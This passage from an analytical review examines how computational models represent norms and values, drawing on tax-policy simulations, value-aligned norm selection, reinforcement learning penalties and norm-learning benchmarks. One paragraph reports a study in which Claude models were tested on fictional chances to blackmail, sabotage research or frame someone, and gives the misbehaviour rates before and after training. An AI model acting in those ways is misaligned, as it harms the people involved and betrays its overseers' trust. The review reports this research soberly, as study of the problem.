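One reason is that the Gini index doesn't depend on who owns what, so it would stay the same if an evader and a taxpayer swapped fortunes. Norms that score well on equality can therefore leave the evaders anywhere in the ranking, and those who avoid detection do very well, since they pay no tax and still collect their share of the fund. In the run that Montes and Sierra illustrate, most evaders finish as the richest agents. The fairness norms, however, must take a lot from the upper groups to bring undetected evaders down. This also pushes many honest agents into the lower half of the original range of wealth, so the gaps between agents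 shrink as a side effect.

The conflict is milder than the fairness score of −0.28 suggests. With no taxes or fines, that score is −0.59. The equality norms raise it to −0.28 by increasing the share of evaders in the poorest group from about 20 to 36 per cent. The fairness norms raise the equality score from 0.34 to 0.60. Each set of norms therefore improves the other value by a similar amount, 0.31 for fairness and 0.26 for equality.

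Some of the asymmetry remains if we compare these gains with the best that the program achieved. The fairness norms deliver about 43 per cent of the possible gain in equality, and the equality norms only about 20 per cent of the possible gain in fairness. But both equality and fairness are higher than they were without the norms, so it is misleading to say that one comes at the expense of the other. A negative score means only that fewer than half of the evaders are in the poorest group, and there's no obvious reason why falling below half should count as harming fairness.

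Another reason for caution is that the search stops once it finds norms that score above 0.9, so the "best" norms for equality are just the first to score that high. Other norms might score as well on equality and much better on fairness. The formulas allow this. If 190 taxpayers had 50 each and ten evaders had 45 each, the society would score 0.99 on equality and 1 on fairness. It's less clear that the four norms could produce such a society, because on average at least half of the evaders escape detection in every round.

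### How compatible two values are

Montes and Sierra measure how compatible a set of values is under given norms by the norms' lowest score on any of those values. The compatibility of equality and fairness is −0.28 under the equality norms and 0.60 under the fairness norms. To find the best compromise, the program searched for norms whose lowest score on the two values was as high as possible, and found norms that score 0.74 on both.

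It isn't obvious that a government should choose this compromise. The program also searched for norms that maximise the product of the two scores, with an adjustment so that two negative scores don't multiply into a positive one. Those norms score 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness. Equality is 0.03 lower than under the 0.74 compromise and fairness is 0.14 higher, a trade many people would accept. In the run that Montes and Sierra illustrate, the 0.74 compromise also splits the society into a richer cluster and a poorer one, with all the evaders in the same cluster. The scores don't show this split, and someone who valued equality might mind living in a two-class society more than the Gini index implies.

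Compatibility in this sense depends on the norms as well as the values. The compatibility of the same two values ranges from −0.28 to 0.74 when only the tax rules change. So some available norm may serve both fairness and equality, even if, as Riad and colleagues point out, ensuring fairness doesn't necessarily support equality.

A minimum score on each value can also describe one person's attitude to a set of norms. In Sileno and Zurek's framework, an agent judges norms by the outcomes they oblige, permit or prohibit, and can set a minimum for each value. An agent who insisted on at least 0.7 for both equality and fairness would endorse the compromise norms but reject the norms that are best for fairness, which score only 0.60 on equality.

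### Guessing the value from the tax rules

Montes and Sierra also measured each norm's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit among members of a team. A norm's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the score, averaged over all 24 orders in which the four norms can be added one at a time to a society with no taxes or fines.

| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
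|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Each column uses the norms the program found for that value. Each column's total is the full improvement over a society without taxes or fines, from 0.34 to 0.95 for equality and from −0.59 to 0.93 for fairness.

Inferring a society's values from its rules can be misleading, as these numbers show. The society that values only equality catches evaders about as often as the one that values only fairness, and its fine is slightly higher. The fine contributes almost nothing to equality, but a genetic algorithm can leave a number that hardly affects the score more or less where chance put it. An observer who saw only the rules would probably conclude, wrongly, that this society cared about punishing tax evasion.

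The tax rate of 1 per cent for the poorest group is just as misleading, because it looks like kindness to the poor but belongs to the fairness norms, which also give that group only 2 per cent of the fund and keep its members at the bottom. Legislators tend to publish their reasons, but here an observer would need to compare what happened under these norms and under others to identify the value.

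### Measuring a norm's support for a value, or assigning it

A designer can decide in advance which values a norm serves, instead of simulating a society to find out. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, give each norm a number from −1 to 1 for each value. The number is 1 if the norm fully promotes the value, −1 if it fully sets the value back, and 0 if it doesn't affect the value. A program then chooses the best combination of candidate norms, leaving out combinations that are contradictory or redundant.

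Their example is border control at an airport, where the values are free movement and safety. A rule that lets all passengers cross freely scores 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. Rules that make passengers register a passport or fill in a form score −1 and 1. If the society gives free movement a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, the free-crossing rule is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and each of the others is worth −2 + 1 = −1, so the program should choose free crossing alone. Yet Serramia and colleagues report that it also requires a form, either for locals only or for visitors only. It would do that if it counted the values each rule promotes but not those it harms. The choice of norms can thus depend heavily on how the designer sets and combines a few numbers.

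A later version makes the numbers less arbitrary. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, start with judgments about actions. For each value, someone rates how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (*a*) and how praiseworthy it is to skip it (*b*), both from −1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action then supports the value to the degree

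(a − b) / 2.

A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets some fraction of the obligation's number, which the decision-maker chooses.

In one example, agents walking to a destination find rubbish in their way, and the values are civility and timeliness. Cleaning it up rates 0.8 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness, while skipping it rates 0 for civility and 0.5 for timeliness. An obligation to clean scores (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 on civility and (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 on timeliness. If civility counts double, the total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all the rubbish in sight totals 0, because it takes so much longer, and permission to kick rubbish aside totals −1. The program therefore chooses the obligation to clean up what is in the way.

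Anyone who disagrees can now dispute a particular judgment, such as the 0.8. But the score doesn't depend on what happens after the norm comes into force. If agents avoided the duty by taking routes without rubbish, the streets would be no cleaner, and the obligation would still score 0.4 on civility. Montes and Sierra object to assigned support for this reason. They think a norm's support for a value has to come from evidence about the norm's outcomes.

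However, the measured support is only as reliable as the simulation. In the tax model, agents do not decide to start evading when the rate reaches 72 per cent, or to stop when the fines go up. Montes and Sierra left out such reactions to keep the example simple, and expect the best norms to change once agents can reason about whether to comply. Other researchers do work with agents that adapt. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes how to build an environment in which a learning agent comes to act in line with several moral values while pursuing its own goal.

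The designer of a simulation also has to decide what to measure. Montes and Sierra score only the final state, so a society that was very unequal for nine rounds and equal in the tenth would score the same as one that was equal throughout. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, follow Sierra and colleagues in averaging the changes from each state to the next. In their example, a car that always drives slowly scores 0 on safety because it stays safe throughout, while a car that drives fast whenever it is safe scores about −0.22. This ranks the two norms sensibly, but a perfectly safe norm gets the same score as one that has nothing to do with safety. Applied to taxes, the method would give a society that started and stayed equal a lower score than one that went from terrible to moderate inequality. Barez and Torr also treat every possible course of events as equally likely,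 which they admit is a simplification, so a crash that happened once in a million trips would count as much as an ordinary journey.

The two approaches suit different meanings of equality. If equality means equal treatment, a designer can give a tax exemption for older people a negative number from its wording alone. The right number for equality of outcome depends on the population, so one fixed in advance would sometimes be wrong. Two designers who both value "equality" could use different methods and disagree about whether the exemption serves it.

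### Five values at once

Riad and colleagues keep the four norms and add three values, each of which belongs to a particular wealth group. In their model the norms are decision variables, meaning numbers that the program may change, and the values are objectives, meaning scores that it tries to raise. The objectives are as follows:

- The government values equality, measured as before.
- The middle group values fairness, in the sense of making evaders poor.
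- The richest group values its own share of the society's total wealth.
- The second-richest group values its gain in each round, as a fraction of the common fund.
- The poorest group values a low tax rate for itself. Its score is 1 minus that rate.

The second-poorest group has no values, to represent citizens with no particular commitments.

No set of norms is best on all five values, so the program keeps more than one solution. One solution *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The program discards dominated solutions, and economists call the rest a Pareto front. In Montes and Sierra's results, for example, the society without taxes scores 0.34 and −0.59, and the compromise norms dominate it with 0.74 on both values. The compromise norms don't dominate the equality norms, which are worse on fairness but better on equality, so the program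 would keep both.

The table shows the solution that Riad and colleagues picked out as best for each value, with its scores on the others.

| Best solution for | Equality | Fairness | Richest group's share of wealth | Second-richest group's gain | Low tax for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 6.53 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Richest group's share | −0.60 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
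| Second-richest group's gain | −0.49 | 2.83 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Low tax for the poorest | −0.23 | 6.23 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The fairness scores can't be right as they stand. Riad and colleagues use the same formula as Montes and Sierra, 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders in the poorest group, so no score can exceed 1. A score of 7 would require p to be 4, or 400 per cent. The top score is exactly 7 both here and in a separate run with only two values, which suggests that the program measured fairness on a different scale with a maximum of 7. A higher score may still mean that more evaders are poor, but these scores aren't comparable with Montes and Sierra's 0.93 or −0.28.

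The sharpest trade-off is between equality and the wealth of the richest group. If everyone has the same amount, the richest fifth owns a fifth of the total, which is the 0.20 in the first row. If the richest fifth owns everything in equal shares, the Gini index is 0.8 and the equality score is −0.6, which is almost exactly what the program found. In that solution, the poorest group pays tax at 98 per cent. No tax rules could fully satisfy both values, because equality requires wealth to be spread evenly, while the other value requires it to be concentrated in the richest group.

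Other pairs are compatible. The solution with the lowest tax for the poorest group also gives the second-richest group nearly its largest possible gain, presumably because the program can pay for that gain by taxing other groups.

Equality and fairness are almost perfectly compatible in the simulation. In the run with only these two values, the best solution for fairness scored 0.99993 on equality, and the best for equality scored 0.999996, so maximising fairness lowered equality by less than a hundredth of one per cent. The 0.76 in the table is consistent with this, because Riad and colleagues report that other solutions with the maximum fairness score came within 0.03 per cent of the best equality score. They explain that there are too few evaders for their poverty to have much effect on the Gini index.

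That harmony is partly an illusion, because the fairness score depends on an evader's rank and not on how much poorer the evader is. At an equality score of 0.99993, the average gap between two citizens is less than a hundredth of one per cent of average wealth. The evaders are in the poorest group, but they are practically as rich as everyone else. A citizen who wanted evaders to suffer would be unlikely to call this a success. If fairness required evaders to be at least, say, 20 per cent poorer than other people, equality would be somewhat lower.

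An apparent conflict can also come from a poor search. Riad and colleagues tried four search algorithms, and on the two-value problem, most of one algorithm's solutions were dominated by those the others found. Someone who had used only that algorithm would have overestimated how much equality and fairness conflict. The same algorithm was among the best on the five-value problem, so its weakness was hard to foresee.

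### Norms that depend on values, and a value that depends on a norm

Riad and colleagues say their model handles independent sets of norms and values. The sets are independent in one sense, since they are listed separately and the program can change a tax rate without changing the definition of equality. This is useful because a designer can score the same norms on a new value, or the same value under new norms.

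But the program still derives the numbers in the norms from the values, by selection. The designers decided that there would be taxes, detection and fines, and the values determine only how high they are. Even so, if the values on the list changed, the program would select different norms, so most people wouldn't call the norms independent of the values.

The lists aren't completely separate either. The poorest group's value is 1 minus its tax rate, and that rate is one of the twelve numbers in the norms. So the model defines one of its five values by a norm, which the independence claim rules out. Riad and colleagues could have avoided this by having the poorest group value the money it keeps, which would depend on all four norms.

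The norms also affect who holds which values, because each wealth group has its own values and agents change groups as they gain or lose money. An agent who rises from the poorest group to the middle one stops caring about low taxes for the poor and starts wanting evaders to be poor. People's values may well shift a little when they become richer, but in this simulation the number of times an agent's values change depends only on the tax rules.

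A search with several values produces a set of solutions, so someone still has to choose one. In a version of the model from October 2023, Riad and colleagues let the agents vote according to their preferences among norms rather than their values. Each agent gives most of the weight (0.8, for example) to a favourite norm and votes for the solution in which the weighted sum of the norms' numbers is highest. An agent whose favourite is the fine will therefore tend to vote for a high fine, whatever its effect on equality or other values. This is the closest the model comes to a norm that doesn't derive from a value, but the agents can choose only among solutions that have already survived the comparison by values. One could also say that an agent who wants high fines for their own sake values punishment, in which case the vote just brings in another value.

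### A society without old people

Each agent in this model has a current wealth, a previous wealth, a wealth group and a marker for whether it evades tax. The model includes neither ages nor queues, so it can't test the example about older people.

The closest thing to it in the results is the tax rate of the poorest group. Riad and colleagues say that a rate near zero for this group would significantly reduce equality, because the group would not be treated like the rest. But their best solution for equality taxes the poorest at only about 1.3 per cent and still gets an almost perfect equality score, so their explanation again fits equal treatment but not their formula.

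A modeller could easily include older people by giving each agent an age and adding a thirteenth number to the norms, a separate tax rate for agents over 65. The program would adjust that rate to increase measured equality. If exempting older agents reduced equality, the program would keep the exemption only if it served some other value on the list, such as respect for age.

Unlike the simulated society, the community in the original example keeps its exemption whether or not the exemption serves equality. Real communities may do this out of habit, because older people vote for it, or because everyone wrongly believes that everyone else approves. To represent such a community, a modeller would have to hold the exemption fixed and measure how well it serves equality in different populations. Montes and Sierra's alignment score is well suited to that, but a search for the best norms would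 change the exemption as soon as another tax rate scored better.

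## Agent designs that represent norms and values separately

Unlike the tax program, a passenger in a priority seat can't replace the rule with one that scores better, and a robot on the same bus couldn't either, because the rule was already in place when it boarded. A software agent in this position has to store rules it did not choose alongside its goals. Several recent designs represent the two separately.

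### Choosing among acceptable actions

In Sileno and Zurek's framework, an agent takes the highest-scoring action that its norms accept. They write this as

a*(s) = argmaxₐ v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR.

Here s is the situation, a is an action, v(s, a) is how well that action does on the agent's values, and AR is the set of acceptable situation-action pairs. If the agent has several values, v can be a weighted sum of the action's scores on each one.

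Suppose a passenger is sitting in a priority seat while a fit woman of 70 and a young man on crutches stand nearby. The table gives invented scores for two values, care and comfort, and totals for two passengers who weight them differently. The caring passenger gives care a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3, while the comfort-loving passenger gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Action | Care for need | Own comfort | Total for the caring passenger | Total for the comfort-loving passenger |
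|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay seated | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Give the seat to the woman of 70 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Give the seat to the man on crutches | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Without any norms, the caring passenger gives the seat to the man on crutches and the comfort-loving passenger stays seated. If a norm forbids staying seated while an older or injured person stands, two actions remain acceptable, and both passengers give the seat to the man on crutches. The comfort-loving passenger has to stand either way, so even a weak concern for need is enough to decide who gets the seat. But if the norm requires passengers to give the seat to anyone over 65, only one action is acceptable. Both passengers then give the seat to the woman, which is the worst of the three options by either passenger's values.

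Sileno and Zurek warn that norms can exclude high-value actions in this way, and conclude that someone has to keep checking the norms. The formula doesn't provide this check, because v doesn't affect AR.

A designer also has to decide how the agent should treat actions that no rule mentions. For example, the passenger could get up and walk away without offering the seat to anyone. A permissive default allows this because no rule forbids it, while a restrictive default doesn't, because the agent may do only what the norms explicitly permit or require. The restrictive default would be inconvenient on a bus but might suit a robot that hands out medicine.

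Values do affect the norms when two rules collide. Suppose the bus company also forbids passengers to change places while the bus is moving. Until the next stop, every option breaks a rule. Sileno and Zurek let the agent's values help to decide which rule gives way. The caring passenger would score 0.63 by breaking the rule about changing places and only 0.30 by breaking the one about priority seats, so she would get up. (A sensible designer would add safety to her values first.)

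### Following a norm and endorsing it

In this framework, whether an agent can readily follow a community's norms depends on how well those norms fit its own. Whether it endorses them depends on the minimums it sets for its values. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets every minimum, weakly acceptable if it meets only some, and strongly unacceptable if it meets none.

A passenger whose own rule is never to refuse an older person a seat can follow the strict age rule without difficulty. Suppose she requires an action to score at least 0.5 on care and 0 on comfort. Giving the seat to the fit woman scores 0.2 on care and 0 on comfort, so it meets only the comfort minimum, and she endorses the rule only weakly. If her comfort minimum is 0.1 instead, the action meets neither minimum. She then finds the rule strongly unacceptable but may still follow it. The framework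 can therefore represent people like the Saudi husbands, although it doesn't represent what they think their neighbours expect.

However, the test examines only what a rule requires, not what it forbids. A passenger whose minimum for care is only 0.1 would fully endorse the obligation to seat the woman, even though it prevents the passenger from helping the man on crutches. Sileno and Zurek mention that similar tests are possible for prohibitions but don't spell them out.

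A designer could try to replace values with obligations in two obvious ways. The first is to oblige the caring passenger to take her highest-scoring action, which is to give the seat to the man on crutches. If he says he is getting off at the next stop, the obligation gives her no guidance, whereas she could still use the full ranking to choose the better remaining option. The second is to forbid every action that scores below, say, 0.25. Staying seated (0.30) and helping the man (0.63) then become equally acceptable. Sileno and Zurek call this kind of conversion lossy for a related reason. An agent with values can adjust its scores as soon as it learns how an action turned out, but an agent with only obligations cannot, and any departure from them counts as a violation.

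They still think the law does something similar by turning minimum levels of value into rules that everyone must follow. If they are right, many legal norms come from values. A system would then store norms separately because people can apply and check them more easily than values, not because they have a separate origin.

### Penalties instead of constraints

Many learning agents have no separate list of norms. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" as possible, and a designer can include a norm by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. The agent may still break the norm if doing so brings enough reward to outweigh the penalty. For example, a penalty of 0.4 for staying seated would lower the comfort-loving passenger's score for that option from 0.80 to 0.40, which is still higher than the 0.18 for getting up,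 so he stays seated. He gets up only if the penalty exceeds 0.62, and someone who loved comfort even more would need a larger penalty.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that a reward can't represent a concept like "forbidden", because rewards come in degrees. They also object to mixing moral penalties with other rewards. Their example is the Pac-Man experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, which Riad and colleagues criticised for defining values as norms. The ordinary game gives 200 points for eating a scared ghost. The program learned a second set of rewards from demonstrations of good behaviour, and this set strongly penalised eating ghosts. It then switched between a strategy for scoring points and one based on the demonstrations. But the second set also rewarded clearing the board, so it combined playing well with behaving well. Knoks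 and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

They prefer the design of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which each value has its own reward and the agent satisfies the values in a fixed order of importance. But they object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than a child's welfare.

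Penalties and bonuses can still work well in practice. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent learned from the task reward alone. Another received extra rewards for being predictable, aligning values and recognising who had the advantage, three principles that the researchers think underlie human norms. Only the second agent did about as well as a language model using the same principles. This is good evidence for including norms in some form, but it doesn't show whether constraints would have worked better than extra rewards, because the first agent had neither.

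### Value-norm equilibrium

Norms and values that agree at first can later diverge. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues discuss how to detect and respond to this in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026). They define a sociotechnical system as people, organisations and the software agents that act for them. The system is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that members can comply with the norms while acting on their values. These norms are less strict than Sileno and Zurek's constraints, because members may deviate from them if they can justify it.

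Ajmeri and colleagues list six kinds of misalignment, with examples mostly from a pandemic.

| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A person's action and a social norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a social norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone whose values oppose it |
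| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A social norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A social norm and how people behave | Most passengers ignore a strict rule on masks |

A community that values equality but gives older people priority belongs in the fifth row. Ajmeri and colleagues call that row "outdated norms", which is too narrow, because a priority rule might have conflicted with equal treatment from the day the community adopted it.

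An organisation can respond to misalignment by changing its rules (norm revision). Its members can respond by reconsidering how much each value matters to them or becoming aware of a preference they hadn't noticed (value reflection). If passengers resent the age rule, for example, a bus company could extend priority to anyone who needs a seat, or the passengers could conclude that respect for age matters more to them than they had realised.

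Ajmeri and colleagues propose two tipping points. At the first, values shift enough to trigger a revision of the norms. For instance, people may stop complying because they no longer trust an organisation to protect something they care about. At the second, a norm becomes so well established that it permanently changes people's values. The American marriage laws may have reached this second point in the states that passed them. Taiwan's new rule on priority seats is a less convincing example of the first, because the legislators said the rule served an old value better.

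How quickly norms change also matters. People lose trust in norms that lag far behind events, but if a bus company revised its seating rule every week, nobody would be sure who had priority.

All this is a research agenda. Ajmeri and colleagues report no experiments and don't estimate where either tipping point lies. They also point out that existing measures of compliance can't distinguish people who have made a norm their own from people who comply because they fear punishment.

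A more basic worry is that a community could reach equilibrium without good norms, by persuading everyone to like an unfair rule instead of repairing it. Ajmeri and colleagues want value reflection to respect people's autonomy, which would exclude indoctrination but leave many doubtful cases. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model of values should distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. A system that aimed for equilibrium without this distinction could be dangerous.

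An earlier simulation, described in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), shows a more modest use for separate norms and values. Its agents decide whether to wear masks. Their norms are if-then rules, such as "if there is no risk of infection and you are meeting a colleague, don't wear a mask". Their values are weights that depend on the context. An agent might weight health at 0.6 and privacy at 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. An agent that breaks a norm gives a reason, leaving out private facts unless they bear on its own values or the observer's. The observer accepts the reason if the same facts would have led it to the same decision. Agents that chose their reasons this way resolved more conflicts and had better social experiences, while revealing less about themselves.

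Norms in this simulation have their own entries, but they still arise partly from values, because a rule becomes a norm when most agents apply it, and agents choose their actions partly by their values.

### Learning norms that serve no evident value

An agent has reason to store a community's norms separately because it can't work out many of them from values alone. For example, someone who cares deeply about fairness still has to look to find out where a queue starts.

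*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can pick up such norms by living among agents that follow them. The model controls a newcomer who runs simple errands in a simulated place such as a café, like ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents all follow the same hidden norm, one of 50. Some norms require queues to form zigzags or staircases, while others assign seats by shirt colour or forbid anyone to move on every third turn. Agents can break the norm, but a red X then appears on the offender for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to run new errands using whatever it believes the norm to be. Li and colleagues designed these tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

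| Newcomer | Errands completed | Tests with all errands completed and no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its instructions | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 100% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly follows a norm once the norm is stated explicitly, so its main difficulty is finding out what the norm is. The human figure overstates how well people do, because it uses the best performance on each norm and covers only half of the norms.

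The models learned mainly from their own mistakes, less from seeing others break the norm, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that nobody was allowed to come within six squares of an agent from another group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised the hypothesis only after receiving a penalty itself. People reported relying mostly on watching others, or on a mixture of watching and their own mistakes. Extra training on similar norms raised a small model's success rate from 0 to 13.7 per cent at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from how others behaved.

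These norms support the independence claim in one respect, because a newcomer couldn't infer from the values of equality or care that people in orange shirts sit at the top left. But a norm with arbitrary content can still have a purpose. A café needs some shape of queue, and a zigzag works as long as everyone uses it. The value of order explains why the café has a norm for queuing, but not why the queue is a zigzag. The ban on moving every third turn doesn't seem to have any such purpose.

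In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a separate component for norms helps. A newcomer joined two other language models in discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as using the made-up word "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that only remembered the last ten discussions hardly ever learned the rule, even when it used a leading model. Adding a component solely to edit the newcomer's answers to fit the local norm helped a great deal, though results varied widely between norms.

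But the component also picked up habits that weren't norms. In one community, the only rule was to include a particular symbol. The component also treated a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every answer, though these were quirks of individual members. When Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave some members habits that used up words, such as opening with a sonnet, newcomers kept copying them and did much worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

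Li and colleagues found less of this problem. They added an irrelevant habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and the model never mistook the habit for the norm. The difference may be because a red X marked each offender, which is a much clearer signal than silence. Still, representing norms separately doesn't guarantee that an agent will identify them correctly.

Language models can also learn a norm from examples or from the reasons behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the two using fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant also explained its ethical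 reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on thoughtful advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked as well as the best case-based training with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching principles and examples together works best. The results suggest that a model applies a norm more reliably in unfamiliar situations if it learns why the norm exists. The training doesn't put norms and values in different parts of the model, so the results aren't evidence for storing them separately.

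### The cost of a norm

Separate norms give a modeller a lot of freedom, perhaps too much. With three possible actions, there are seven ways to decide which are acceptable, not counting the one that forbids everything. With ten actions, there are 1,023. A modeller can explain any choice by supposing that a norm forbade the alternatives. Behaviour often can't show which values led to a choice, since the ban on staying seated makes the caring passenger and the comfort-loving one act alike.

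The other half of the objection is that such a design accepts norms nobody can justify. If norms had to come from values, a rule that left-handed people board first would need a value to support it, but a designer who lists norms separately can add the rule without one. That rule is harmless, but the same design would let a robot clerk turn immigrants away just because a rule requires it.

This freedom is an advantage in a model that describes a community, because real communities have norms that nobody can justify, but it is dangerous in an agent that acts among people. Deriving every norm from values is only a partial safeguard, because a designer can always make up a value to fit the norm.

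The best reason for keeping norms and values apart is that it makes bad norms visible. The earlier passenger example provides a simple measure:

cost of a norm = best score among all actions − best score among acceptable actions.

The ban on staying seated lowers the best possible score on care for need by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the best action is still available. The strict age rule lowers it by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If a designer builds the age rule into the value by adding 1 to the score for seating the woman, that action scores 1.2. It is then the best of all the actions as well as the best acceptable one, so the calculated reduction is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The rule is just as bad for the man on crutches, but the system can no longer detect that harm.

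The measure works only with suitable values. If it included the comfort-loving passenger's wish to sit, the harmless ban would score 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62, and almost any duty would look like a mistake. Knoks and Slavkovik's advice to keep morality separate from self-interest is therefore useful.

Averaging the loss over many journeys would help identify outdated norms. Suppose the age rule causes a loss of 0.7 on one evening in ten and none on the others, an average of 0.07. A bus company might accept that for the sake of a simple rule. If older passengers became fitter and the loss arose on four evenings in ten, the average would rise to 0.28, and the company might review the rule. This would be a norm revision in Ajmeri and colleagues' sense, but prompted by a change in the facts rather than in anyone's values.

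A system can detect a bad norm in this way even if the norm came from a value, as the company may have derived the age rule from care. The system needs to keep a record of care that doesn't mention the rule, and to keep the rule even when it stops serving care. The rule could be a penalty instead of a constraint, provided that the system stored the penalty separately from the other rewards. The optimised tax rules are a partial exception, because a program that can recalculate its norms will replace a bad one without having to identify it first.

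Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that a system that stores only a ranking of what people prefer contains no reasons for those preferences, so the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary shift in taste. They want models that record how values and norms justify one another, but they admit this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

A system that could measure how much following each norm harms its values would still need a policy for norms that do too much harm. The measurement might be wrong, because someone has to supply the scores, and a robot that broke every rule it considered too harmful would be hard to trust. The robot could instead follow the age rule and report the problem to the bus company.
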